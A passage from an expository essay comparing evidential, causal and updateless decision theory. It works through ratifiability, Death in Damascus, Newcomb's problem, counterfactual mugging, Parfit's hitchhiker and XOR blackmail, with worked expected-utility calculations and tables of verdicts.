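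Jeffrey's own example was a prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner serves 4 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 10 years. Suppose a prisoner is nearly certain that the other will decide as she does, but thinks that a slip in carrying out her decision would be no evidence about what he does. If she has decided to confess, she expects him to confess too, so she would serve about 4 years by confessing and about 10 by staying silent. If she has decided to stay silent, she expects him to do the same, so she would serve about a year less by confessing. Confessing is therefore the only ratifiable decision, although EDT would recommend silence without the ratifiability requirement.

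Some problems have no ratifiable act. In Death in Damascus, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already forecast where she will be and made an appointment there. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and she dies if and only if she is where he has gone. Khan gives survival a utility of 10 and fleeing a cost of 1:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
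| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death's forecasts are 99% accurate, V(stay) = 0.1 and V(flee) = −0.9. EDT recommends staying, because she will almost certainly die either way and staying saves the fare. CDT's recommendation depends on what she expects to do. If f is her probability of fleeing, the probability that Death is in Aleppo is x = 0.01 + 0.98f. Then U(stay) = 10x and U(flee) = 9 − 10x.

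| Probability of fleeing | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | U(stay) | U(flee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.304 | 3.04 | 5.96 |
| 0.449 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

If she is sure she will stay, fleeing looks better, and if she is sure she will flee, staying looks better. Brian Skyrms modelled what happens when an agent like this keeps thinking. She raises the probability of whichever act currently looks better, revises her beliefs about Death in light of the change, and compares the acts again. Starting from even odds, she leans towards staying. By the time her probability of fleeing is down to 0.3 she would be leaning the other way, so she settles in between, at 0.449, where the acts are equally good. (Khan puts this point at 0.474, but with these payoffs staying would then be worth 4.75 and fleeing 4.25, so she would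 not settle there.)

Philosophers disagree about what the settling point means. On Skyrms's account it is a state of indecision, because the agent can only stay or flee. Joyce treats the mixture as something she can choose if she has a suitable chance device, and it is then the only ratifiable choice. He has her deliberate this far because of a principle he calls Full Information, which *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* quotes. It says that an agent should act on her assessments only if they take account of all the freely available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause, and her own leanings are such evidence, since they tell her about Death. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that a rival account of mixed decisions miscalculates expected utilities in many such cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's version.

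Schwarz describes a case where ending up undecided is dangerous. Death predicts the agent's choice of city correctly only 60% of the time, but his sister will kill the agent if the agent ends up unsure what to do. It seems that the agent should simply pick a city, yet neither choice is ratifiable. An agent who insists on ratifiability therefore gets no usable advice, so anyone comparing two theories through their ratifiable choices must first confirm that such choices exist.

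### When the agent knows her own mixed strategy

Jeffrey's distinction between a decision and its execution can be turned into a theorem about when EDT and CDT agree. The setting is a Bayes net, which is a causal graph together with the probability of each variable given its parents. A node D represents the agent's mixed strategy, a probability for each act, and an arrow runs from D to the act A. The theorem needs these assumptions:

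- **Maximisation.** The agent gives an act more than a small minimum probability ε only if it has the highest expected utility. An EDT agent uses V for this and a CDT agent uses U.
- **Exploration.** She gives every act a probability of at least ε, so that V is always defined.
- **Ratifiability.** When she evaluates the acts, she already knows which mixed strategy she is going to choose.
- **Implementability.** D is the only parent of A. Other things may depend on how her randomisation turns out, but only if they come causally after it.

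Under these assumptions, the same mixed strategies are consistent choices for an EDT agent and a CDT agent. Suppose the agent knows that D = d. D is the only parent of her act, so knowing its value screens the act off from everything further upstream. Conditioning on an act whose parents are all observed gives the same probabilities as intervening on it, so V(a) = U(a) for every act a, given d. A strategy therefore meets EDT's maximisation condition exactly when it meets CDT's, and the other assumptions are the same for both.

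The agent doesn't need to know about her genes, upbringing or motives, as long as they influence the act only through D. She might know her strategy from her source code or from experience. Logical inductors, a type of learning algorithm, seem to acquire this knowledge without help.

In Newcomb's problem, both theories then recommend two-boxing. Suppose ε is 0.01, and the predictor knows the agent's strategy but can't foresee the outcome of her randomisation. He fills the opaque box with the same probability q that she gives to one-boxing. Given q, V(one box) = q × $1,000,000, and V(both boxes) is $1,000 higher. The only consistent strategy is therefore to two-box with probability 0.99, the highest the rules allow. Its expected payoff is $10,990. One-boxing with probability 0.99 has an expected payoff of $990,010, but under either theory, an agent who knew she was following that strategy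 would expect to gain $1,000 by switching to two-boxing.

The same thing happens in the twins' problem, where mutual cooperation gives each twin 3 and mutual defection gives each 2. If the twins know their shared strategy but randomise separately, neither twin's act is evidence about the other's, and defecting scores 2 more than cooperating. Both defect with a probability of 0.99 and get 2.01 on average, although they would each have got 2.99 if both had cooperated with that probability. So EDT and CDT recommend the same acts in these problems, but those acts go against the ex ante optimal policy. An agent following UDT compares strategies before fixing D, when each strategy is still evidence about the box or the other twin, so she one-boxes and cooperates.

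An EDT agent arguably ought to compare strategies in this way too, since she is choosing a strategy. She would then value each d conditional on D = d, and the theorem would no longer apply. But she can't make that comparison if she is already certain which strategy she will choose, because every other value of D then has probability zero. The theorem therefore describes an agent who evaluates acts given a known strategy, and its result comes more from requiring ratifiability than from EDT as usually stated.

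A version of Sobel's popcorn problem shows how two agents who satisfy the theorem can still act differently. A filmgoer is nearly sure that the stall in the lobby has sold out of popcorn. She also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal message when there is popcorn, and that she will go to the lobby if and only if the message influences her. Going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, while staying in her seat is worth −5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. She gives popcorn a probability of 0.05 overall, 0.95 if she goes and 0.01 if she stays.

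Then V(go) = 9 and V(stay) = −0.05, but U(go) = −9 and U(stay) = −0.25. If an EDT agent becomes sure she will go, she also becomes nearly sure there is popcorn, and going still looks best. A CDT agent who becomes sure she will stay is even more confident that there is none. If slips are no evidence about popcorn, both strategies are ratifiable under both theories (ignoring the small exploration probability), and each agent settles on a different one. Sobel thinks this refutes Eells, since it is foolish to fetch popcorn when you have good reason to think there isn't any. A defender of Eells could answer that if the filmgoer knows a calculation moved her rather than a hidden message, her leaning towards the lobby is no longer evidence of popcorn. The probability of popcorn then stays at 0.05, and EDT also recommends staying. But this requires her to know the cause of her leaning as well as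 the leaning itself.

The implementability assumption also excludes important cases. In a variant that Sobel credits to Bas van Fraassen, whatever would stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision would probably stop the other in the same way. Even when a prisoner knows his own decision, failing to carry it out is then evidence that the other prisoner failed too. This makes silence the ratifiable act, the opposite of what Jeffrey wanted, and he gave up ratifiability as a general solution. Sobel finds it hard to imagine strokes and truth drugs affecting two prisoners in this correlated way. The correlation is much easier to imagine with a predictor who can foresee how a coin will land.

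In Death in Damascus, suppose Death knows the woman's probability f of fleeing but can't foresee how her coin will land, and so goes to Aleppo with probability 0.01 + 0.98f either way. The theorem applies, and f = 0.449 is consistent under both theories, with an expected payoff of 4.50. The ex ante optimal policy is slightly different. Her expected payoff, averaged over her acts, is 0.1 + 18.6f − 19.6f², which reaches its maximum of 4.51 at f = 0.474, the number Khan reports.

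If Death can foresee the coin too, the expected payoff is only 0.1 − f. Staying is then ex ante optimal, and EDT recommends it. The CDT agent still settles at f = 0.449 and values each act at 4.5, although her strategy has an expected payoff of −0.35. XOR blackmail doesn't fit the theorem's framework, but it is an informal counterexample.

### Approximate self-knowledge

Few agents know their own probabilities exactly. An approximate version of the theorem allows the agent to be unsure of D, provided that under every strategy she considers possible, the logarithm of each act's probability is within ε of its true value. Her act then gives her little evidence about D. For any hypothesis K, P(a | K) and P(a) are both averages of numbers within a factor of e^ε of the true probability of a, so the ratio P(K | a)/P(K) lies between e^(−2ε) and e^(2ε). As ε approaches zero, so do the differences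 between V and U.

In Newcomb's problem, ε has to be very small. Suppose the agent thinks her probability of one-boxing is equally likely to be 50.49% or 49.51%, and that the opaque box is full in the first case and empty in the second. She knows her probability to within half a percentage point, but V(one box) = $504,900 and V(both boxes) = $496,100, so EDT still recommends one box. If the possibilities are 50.04% and 49.96%, the values are $500,400 and $500,600, and she takes both. Conflicts between the theories are common because the threshold is low, and self-knowledge has difficulty removing them for the same reason.

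The approximate version also replaces the maximisation rule with a fixed rule under which the agent's strategy changes continuously with her beliefs. She still picks the best act whenever it is better than the others by more than ε. Because the rule is continuous, we can use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous function from the set of mixed strategies to itself always has a fixed point, meaning a strategy that it leaves unchanged. Here the function takes the strategy the agent expects to follow and returns the one she would choose with that expectation, so at a fixed point she chooses the strategy she expects to follow.

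Brouwer's theorem therefore guarantees at least one stable strategy for each theory, even in Death in Damascus. It doesn't guarantee that an EDT agent's stable strategies are close to a CDT agent's. One can design selection rules for both that come within ε of any strategy the exact theorem allows, but two rules chosen independently may lead to different strategies. Brouwer's theorem also doesn't show that an agent who starts deliberating away from a fixed point will reach one.

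### Huttegger's reconciliation

Skyrms found that deliberation can get stuck before the theories agree. Let g be the difference between P(full | one box) and P(full | both boxes). In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent prefers both boxes once g falls below 0.001. Following Jeffrey and Eells, Skyrms assumed that g shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either choice. Suppose, for example, that g = 3.92p(1 − p), where p is her probability of taking both boxes. At even odds g is 0.98, so she leans towards one box and p falls. When p reaches about 0.00026, g is 0.001 and the acts are equally good. If p falls any further, two-boxing looks better and p rises again. She therefore ends up almost certain, but never fully certain, that she will take one box. She reaches certainty of two-boxing only if p starts above 0.99974.

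In Skyrms's model the correlation disappears only if the agent becomes certain what she will do, whereas Eells thought it disappears because she learns about her own attitudes. Huttegger therefore separates g from p by letting the two conditional probabilities change independently of p. They move towards each other as she deliberates, and once they are equal they stay equal. She may start out leaning towards one box, but g keeps shrinking even when the acts are momentarily tied. After that, two-boxing looks better, and she becomes certain to two-box. Huttegger points out that she has no reason to stop deliberating at the tie, since her act is still correlated with the contents of the box and she may learn more by thinking further. The result requires only that g eventually fall below 0.001 and stay there, however fast the conditional probabilities move.

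Khan applied the model to Death in Damascus and found that it doesn't reconcile the theories there. With the payoffs above, V(stay) is higher than V(flee) exactly when P(Aleppo | stay) + P(Aleppo | flee) is above 0.9, where "Aleppo" means that Death is there. If the two probabilities approach each other at the same speed, their sum stays constant. With 99% accuracy they start at 0.01 and 0.99 and meet at 0.5, so the sum is always 1 and the EDT agent becomes certain to stay. If Death is worse at foreseeing flight and the second probability starts at 0.8, the sum is 0.81 and the EDT agent becomes certain to flee. A CDT agent wouldn't become certain of either act. Other ways of moving the probabilities could lead the EDT agent to the CDT agent's mixture, but only if the speeds of the two processes are just right, which Khan considers contrived.

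The model doesn't connect the agent's final belief about Death with her final choice, which is part of the difficulty. In the first case, she ends up certain that she will stay but thinks there is only a 50% chance that Death predicted this, even though his forecasts are 99% accurate. If her belief had to match her probability of fleeing, as it does in the theorem, the only resting point would be the mixture of 0.449. Huttegger considers a similar link for Newcomb's problem, where a woman who is certain to two-box might come to believe that the box is empty, but he doesn't make it a general premise. Without this link, the absence of correlation between act and state isn't enough to ensure agreement in problems where the best act depends on what the agent expects to do.

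### Agents who do not know themselves well enough

All of these arguments require the agent to know herself well. Lewis accepted that, if rationality includes self-knowledge, the tickle defence shows that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent. But he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational people, who may be moved by something other than their beliefs and desires or may be unable to tell how strong these are. Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since few people can weigh every relevant dependency hypothesis, and that a comparison of two theories should use the best version of each. He also borrows Robert Stalnaker's point that people may have unconscious beliefs, but their beliefs about those beliefs can be unconscious too.

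This reply works for a comparison between ideal agents, but it doesn't establish whether the theories agree about a particular smoker. If she can't tell whether she has the craving, the first row of the smoking table applies to her and the theories disagree. Unconscious knowledge of the craving removes the disagreement only if that knowledge affects the probabilities she uses to choose.

A predictor may also know more about the agent than she does, and Huttegger accepts that EDT may then recommend one-boxing. If, after careful deliberation, she still assigns a 60% probability to a full box given that she one-boxes and 50% given that she doesn't, V is $99,000 higher for one-boxing. He says that such an agent doesn't act with "integrity", meaning that her choice isn't based purely on her beliefs, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. She has to regard part of her own decision-making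 as an outside observer would. That may well be uncomfortable, but Newcomb's problem doesn't rule it out, and Huttegger doesn't claim that believing one is in this position is irrational.

A predictor's accuracy doesn't show whether he knows more about the agent's choice than her beliefs and desires reveal. If nearly everyone with her beliefs and desires takes both boxes, a predictor who forecasts two-boxing for all of them is nearly always right, even though her act tells her nothing about what is in the box. A predictor who also foresees the exceptions can have an almost identical record, but in that case EDT would recommend taking one box. To apply the check, we therefore have to ask what the predictor bases his forecast on.

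Some philosophers have tried to remove the correlation without relying on introspection. Frank Ramsey held that a person's present choice is irrelevant, for her, to anything in the past, though other people can treat it as evidence about the past. If he was right, no agent can treat her choice as evidence about a forecast already made, however little she knows about herself. Huttegger makes a weaker claim, since he allows that an agent who lacks integrity can treat her act as such evidence.

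*Egan and Agents* proposes changing EDT instead. The agent picks out a feature that she cares about and can't influence, and asks how well EDT would do if that feature were already settled one way or the other. If treating her acts as evidence would mislead her, she assigns the feature the same probability whichever act she considers. In one example, a state that precedes migraine causes people to eat chocolate, and a chocolate lover is deciding whether to abstain. If she assigns that state the same probability whether or not she eats the chocolate, she eats it, as CDT recommends, even if she doesn't know what causes her appetite. But to use this test she has to know which features her act doesn't influence, and the paper concedes that this brings an element of CDT into EDT.

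## Checking whether new information changes the best plan

The first two checks compare EDT with CDT. To include UDT, we also have to check whether an agent who chooses after an observation can act differently from one who chooses a plan beforehand.

### When the best plan is the best act at each observation

Suppose an agent makes one observation and then performs one act. Every history then contains exactly one observation o, so we can group the histories in UDT's formula by observation:

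EU(π) = Σ_o P(o | π) E[u | o, π]

Two assumptions simplify this sum. The first is that the policy makes no difference to the probability of any observation, so that P(o | π) = P(o). The other is that the payoff after observing o depends only on the act chosen there, so that E[u | o, π] = E[u | o, π(o)]. With both in place,

EU(π) = Σ_o P(o) E[u | o, π(o)]

Changing the act assigned to one observation now changes a single term of the sum. A policy therefore has the highest total exactly when it picks the act with the highest E[u | o, a] at every observation with a positive probability. But E[u | o, a] is just V(a) for an EDT agent who has observed o, so EDT and UDT recommend the same acts. (If an observation has a prior probability of zero, its term vanishes and UDT permits any act there.)

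In the umbrella example, half of all forecasts are for rain. After a dry forecast, taking the umbrella is worth 7.9 and leaving it is worth 9.

| Policy | After a rain forecast | After a dry forecast | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | 7.3 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Take it only if the forecast is rain | 7.3 | 9 | 8.15 |
| Take it only if the forecast is dry | 3 | 7.9 | 5.45 |
| Never take it | 3 | 9 | 6 |

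The best policy combines the best act in each column, a property statisticians call dynamic consistency. In their usual setting, the choice of a decision rule doesn't affect the data, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes that a Bayesian with a given prior is then dynamically consistent in every decision problem. A statistician who guards against the worst case has no fixed prior, because the prior that would justify her rule depends on the problem and on which rules are available.

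The decomposition doesn't mention causes, so it can't show that CDT agrees. Newcomb's problem with a predictor who forecasts the act itself meets both assumptions, since there is only one observation and the payoff depends only on the act chosen. EDT and UDT accordingly both recommend one box, and CDT recommends two. For all three theories to agree, it is enough that:

- the policy doesn't affect the probability of any observation;
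- the payoff after each observation depends on the policy only through the act chosen there;
- after each observation, the act is no evidence about anything it doesn't cause, so that P(K | o, a) = P(K | o).

Given the last condition, V(a) = U(a) after every observation, and the decomposition does the rest. The umbrella example meets all three.

### Sequences of choices

If the agent makes several choices, her earlier acts may affect what she observes later. The result still holds in a game tree with fixed probabilities for the chance moves, provided she has perfect recall. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) defines perfect recall as the condition that all the points in an information set share the same history for the player.

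Suppose an agent with perfect recall has reached an information set I. The probability of reaching a particular point in I is the product of the probabilities of her earlier acts and of the chance moves along the way. Because she has perfect recall, her earlier acts are the same for every point in I, so their probabilities cancel when she works out where in I she might be. Her beliefs at I therefore don't depend on her strategy, and what she can still gain depends only on her choices from I onwards. She can find the best plan by picking the best act at each of her last choices and working backwards. When she reaches a later choice, she has no reason to revise the plan, because she would repeat a calculation she already made in forming it. Her act at I is also no evidence about which point she has reached, so EDT, CDT and UDT agree.

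Suppose the woman with the umbrella first decides whether to buy the forecast for 0.2 units of utility. Without it, the chance of rain is 40%, and her best act is to take the umbrella, which has an expected utility of 7.6. With it, her expected utility is 8.15 − 0.2 = 7.95, so she buys it. Free information can't lower her expected utility in a problem like this, since she can always ignore it.

The result holds under a weaker condition than perfect recall, called A-loss recall, in which every loss of information comes from a player forgetting one of her own acts. Čermák and colleagues report that in games with A-loss recall, the best plans are exactly the time-consistent ones, which they describe as playing the best act in each information set. That description is too weak if it means reconsidering one act at a time. The agent who picks left or right on Monday and forgets her pick by Tuesday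 has A-loss recall. If she plans to pick right on both days, she gets 4 instead of 10, yet changing either pick alone would not improve her payoff. To rule out that plan, she must also be able to revise the rest of it on Monday, so that she can switch to left on both days.

Forgetting a chance event can do more damage. Suppose a coin toss sends a traveller to Paris or Rome, and she sees which. In Rome she can either stop, which yields 1, or go on. In Paris she has to go on. If she goes on, she forgets where she started and then picks left or right. From Paris, left yields 3 and right yields 2. From Rome, left yields 0 and right yields 3. Her best plan is to go on from Rome and pick right, which is worth 2.5 on average. But once she sees that she is in Paris, she would rather pick left later, for 3 instead of 2. Stopping in Rome and picking left is worth only 2 on average, although no change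 to a single act improves it. Čermák and colleagues give a game of this shape in which the best plan is worth (5 − ε)/2 and a set of locally best acts is worth 2.

Without conditions on what a player forgets, even finding the best plan can be hard. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) reports that it is NP-complete to decide whether some strategy reaches a target value or every strategy falls short of it by some margin, so nobody knows a fast general method.

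Sequences also create an ambiguity in EDT when the environment has a hidden state that carries information about the agent. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, distinguish an EDT agent who conditions on her next act from one who conditions on her whole future policy. In their example, a parasite makes people fond of cats. An agent who may later meet a kitten can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Both EDT agents would decline to stroke the kitten, because stroking it is evidence of infection. The one who conditions on her next act still sees the doctor. The other doesn't, because she treats her plan not to stroke kittens as evidence that she is healthy. A CDT agent sees the doctor and strokes the kitten. Conditioning on acts or policies makes no difference to her, since an intervention carries no evidence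 about the hidden state. If there is only one possible hidden state, CDT agrees with the EDT agent who conditions on her next act, but the policy-based EDT agent may still disagree with both. An analyst who checks a sequence therefore has to consider the evidence that the whole plan provides, as well as the evidence from each act.

### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posted in 2009, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000 only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the $100.

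Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, the CDT agent refuses because paying would lose her $100 and gain her nothing. The EDT agent also refuses, because she knows the coin landed tails, so being someone who pays is no longer evidence that she'll win money. The UDT agent pays because she chooses the policy that was worth more before the toss.

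The probability of tails is one half under either policy. The decomposition's other assumption fails, because the payoff on heads depends on the act that the policy assigns to tails. If Omega is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't, paying is the better policy whenever that accuracy is above 50.5%.

Nesov rules out two easy answers. The agent could not have committed in advance, because she heard of the game only after the toss. He also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum universe, so she can't argue that another version of her is collecting the $10,000.

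*Embedded Agency* (2019), on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an equivalent game in which nobody announces a forecast. Alice receives a card that is high or low, and may show it to Bob. Suppose high and low are equally likely, and Alice then loses p² dollars, where p is Bob's probability that her card is high. If she has a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he infers that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she has a high card. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Hiding her low cards reduces her loss when she has a high one.

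### Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb

In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once she is in the city, paying only costs her $1,000, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. If they could foresee this in the desert, they couldn't honestly promise to pay. Judged from the desert, the policies compare as follows:

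EU(pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

EU(refuse) = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

UDT recommends paying. Her payoff in the city depends only on what she does there, but her chance of getting there is 99% if her policy is to pay and 1% if her policy is to refuse.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem comes from Gary Drescher. The agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. She sees that they are full. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, because they can already see the million and taking the other box adds $1,000. UDT recommends taking only the large box, because it compares policies. With a 99% accurate predictor, the policy of taking one box when both are full (and the $1,000 when the large one is empty) has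 an expected value of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for always taking both.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as the hitchhiker's. The arithmetic supports this, since adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's values gives the values for the boxes. They report that most people nevertheless want to take both boxes, while many think that the hitchhiker should pay. They suspect that vivid details and the moral flavour of the driver's kindness explain the difference.

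Under conditions like these, paying can also be the mistake. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes counterfactual blackmail, in which a blackmailer deploys a virus against a victim if he expects her to pay. Suppose she loses 1 by paying and 10 if the virus goes unchecked, and the blackmailer's forecasts are 99% accurate. Once the virus is out, CDT and EDT agents pay, since losing 1 is better than losing 10. But an agent with a policy of paying loses 0.99 on average, while one with a policy of refusing loses only 0.1, because the blackmailer usually leaves people who refuse alone.

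### XOR blackmail

CDT and EDT agree against UDT in counterfactual mugging, the hitchhiker's problem, transparent Newcomb and counterfactual blackmail. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case where EDT is the odd one out. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He writes to her that he has sent the letter if and only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay. (*Termite dilemma* records Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that this isn't blackmail in the ordinary sense.)

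Suppose the predictor is perfect. Once she has the letter, paying means there are no termites, so V(pay) = −$1,000, and refusing means there are, so V(refuse) = −$1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays. A CDT agent refuses, because her payment can't affect the termites and refusing saves her $1,000 whatever the probability of an infestation.

UDT evaluates policies using the prior probability of termites, which we assume is 1%. A homeowner whose policy is to pay gets the letter only when there are no termites, so her policy has an expected value of 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.99 × (−$1,000) = −$10,990. A homeowner whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only when there are termites, and her policy has an expected value of 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,000. UDT therefore recommends refusing. The probability of termites is 1% under either policy, but the letter comes 99% of the time to those who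 pay and 1% of the time to those who refuse.

EDT recommends paying even when the forecasts are imperfect. If they are 99% accurate, a homeowner who has the letter puts the probability of termites at 50% if she refuses and at about 0.01% if she pays, so V(refuse) is −$500,000 and V(pay) is about −$1,100.

### The verdicts compared

An asterisk marks a verdict that is in dispute.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | UDT | What breaks the agreement |
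|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, after a rain forecast | Take it | Take it | Take it | Nothing |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box* | One box | The act is evidence about the forecast |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain* | Smoke* | The act is evidence about a gene |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | The payoff on heads depends on the act on tails |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | The policy affects the chance of reaching the city |
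| Transparent Newcomb, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes* | One box | The policy affects the chance of seeing a full box |
| Counterfactual blackmail, virus deployed | Pay | Pay | Refuse | The policy affects the chance of an attack |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | The policy affects the chance of a letter, and the act is evidence about termites |

EDT has asterisks beside it in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion because of the tickle defence. Whether UDT recommends smoking depends on whether the problem treats the agent's policy as evidence about her genes or as independent of them.

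*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* reports the suggestion that an EDT agent in transparent Newcomb would foresee how badly she was going to do and commit herself to taking one box. It replies that she would need to fully understand the problem and have a chance to commit before she saw the boxes. If the predictor is perfect, nobody who sees a full box takes both, so V(both boxes) is undefined once she has seen a full box. If she leaves undefined acts out of the comparison, she takes one box by default.

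CDT disagrees with the other two theories in Newcomb's problem, UDT does in counterfactual mugging, and EDT does in XOR blackmail. So none of them is a compromise between the other two, and the fact that two of them agree in one problem is poor evidence that they will agree in another.

If each theory recommends exactly one option, a problem with only two options cannot distinguish all three theories, because at least two must recommend the same option. For example, someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may follow EDT or UDT. Presenting her with a separate counterfactual mugging could show which. A CDT agent takes both boxes and refuses to pay, an EDT agent takes one box and refuses, and a UDT agent takes one box and pays.

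### Planning ahead under CDT and EDT

In XOR blackmail, though not in general, CDT and EDT agents agree if both choose a whole policy in advance, and planning this way makes either one nearly a UDT agent. Before she reads any letter, an EDT agent can see that a policy of paying is worth $990 less than a policy of refusing, so she commits to refusing, as a CDT agent would.

In Newcomb's problem, whether new information changes the best plan depends on when the agent plans. Everitt and colleagues let her pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The fine is larger than the $1,000 she would gain by taking both, so anyone who signs takes one box. An EDT agent doesn't sign, because she would take one box anyway. If the predictor hasn't made his forecast yet and is 99% accurate, a CDT agent expects $690,000 with the contract and $11,000 without it, so she signs.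 If he has already made his forecast, she declines, because signing can't affect the contents of the box and would cost her the $300,000 and the $1,000 she could have taken.

CDT and EDT recommend different plans to an agent who plans after the forecast but before looking into the transparent boxes. Under CDT, she plans to take both boxes, because a policy of leaving the $1,000 can only lose her money. Under EDT, she plans to take only the large box, because that policy is strong evidence that the large box is full.

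The difference between CDT and EDT can persist even after an agent decides to become updateless. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* considers an agent who rewrites herself to follow the best policy and then meets Omega, who made its prediction before the rewriting. If she started with CDT, her rewritten self refuses to pay, because the rewriting can't have caused the prediction. If she started with EDT, her rewritten self may pay, because the rewriting is evidence of what Omega predicted.

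CDT and EDT agree on the best plan when the choice of policy passes the first check, meaning that adopting a policy is no evidence about anything it doesn't cause. Making the plan before the forecast is often enough to ensure this, but not if the predictor bases the forecast on something older than the plan, such as the agent's DNA. A CDT agent would also reject some commitments that an EDT agent would make. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would bind herself to one-boxing before the forecast but would refuse to commit to not smoking, since giving up smoking wouldn't improve her chances of avoiding cancer.

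### Whether to keep to the plan

UDT also differs from planning because the agent is supposed to follow the best policy even if she never had a chance to commit to it. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this for their own theory, arguing that if a rational agent would have bound herself to take one box, it must also be rational to act predictably as if she had. Real commitments need foresight and can be expensive, as the $300,000 contract is. An agent who follows the best policy without one gets the benefit without having to plan ahead or pay for a contract.

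Some argue that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. In a version of Newcomb's problem from Everitt and colleagues, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. An EDT agent knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. If the predictor foresees her choice with 99% accuracy, her expected payoff is $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. An agent who follows the best policy can look and still take one box.

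The causal decision theorists Burgess and Joyce accept that it can be rational to bind oneself to an act, and also rational not to perform it if one is not bound. These judgments are consistent because the two choices have different effects. Signing a contract before the forecast makes the million more likely, but leaving $1,000 on the table after the forecast only makes the agent $1,000 poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if, by its own standards, people should stop using it as soon as possible. This is a real drawback, but a defender of CDT can reply that the same would be true of any theory if someone offered its followers a large enough reward for changing.

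The case for abandoning the plan is strongest in counterfactual mugging, because the case there doesn't depend on accepting CDT. An evidentialist who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because one-boxers get rich can still refuse to pay Omega, since nobody in her position gets anything for paying. Her plan to pay was worth $4,950 in expectation because the coin had a 50% chance of landing heads, but she now knows that it landed tails. A defender of UDT can accept all of this and still hold that the payoff on heads should count in her decision. It is hard to see what further fact could settle whether it should.

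One attempt to settle the question makes the game symmetrical. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. Someone who pays on both results gains $9,900 every time, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. This shows that caring about the other result can guarantee a profit. But an EDT agent may pay here too, if she takes her payment on heads as evidence that she would have paid on tails. And in Nesov's original game, the people who are asked for money never gain by paying.

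Appeals to results don't resolve the dispute either. Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that their theory yields higher expected utility, but *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* argues that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. It proposes measuring how well a population would do if everyone in it had to follow a given theory. In counterfactual mugging, the result depends on who belongs to the population. Those who would pay do $4,950 better on average among everyone for whom Omega tosses a coin, but $100 worse among those whom Omega asks for money. The hitchhiker's case has the same structure, but most people find the wider population more natural there, perhaps because refusers so rarely reach the city.

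Even someone who accepts the wider population needs a prior to compare policies. *Embedded Agency* calls UDT an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems but warns that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A person who had never imagined anything like Omega has no policy for dealing with it. She has to work out now what she would have planned then, and her answer depends on the probability she thinks she would have given to Omega's game compared with, say, a game that rewards people for refusing.

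## Problems with forgetting or copies: matching beliefs to decision rules

With perfect recall, an agent's beliefs about where she is in a problem don't depend on her own plan, so CDT, EDT and UDT all give the same answer when she works backwards. That stops being true if she can pass through the same information set twice in one run, or if someone runs several copies of her. To calculate V or U, she then needs a probability for each of the decision points she can't tell apart. There are two main rules for assigning these probabilities. One lets a CDT agent follow the ex ante optimal policy and the other lets an EDT agent do so, but both agents do worse if they swap rules.

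### Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver

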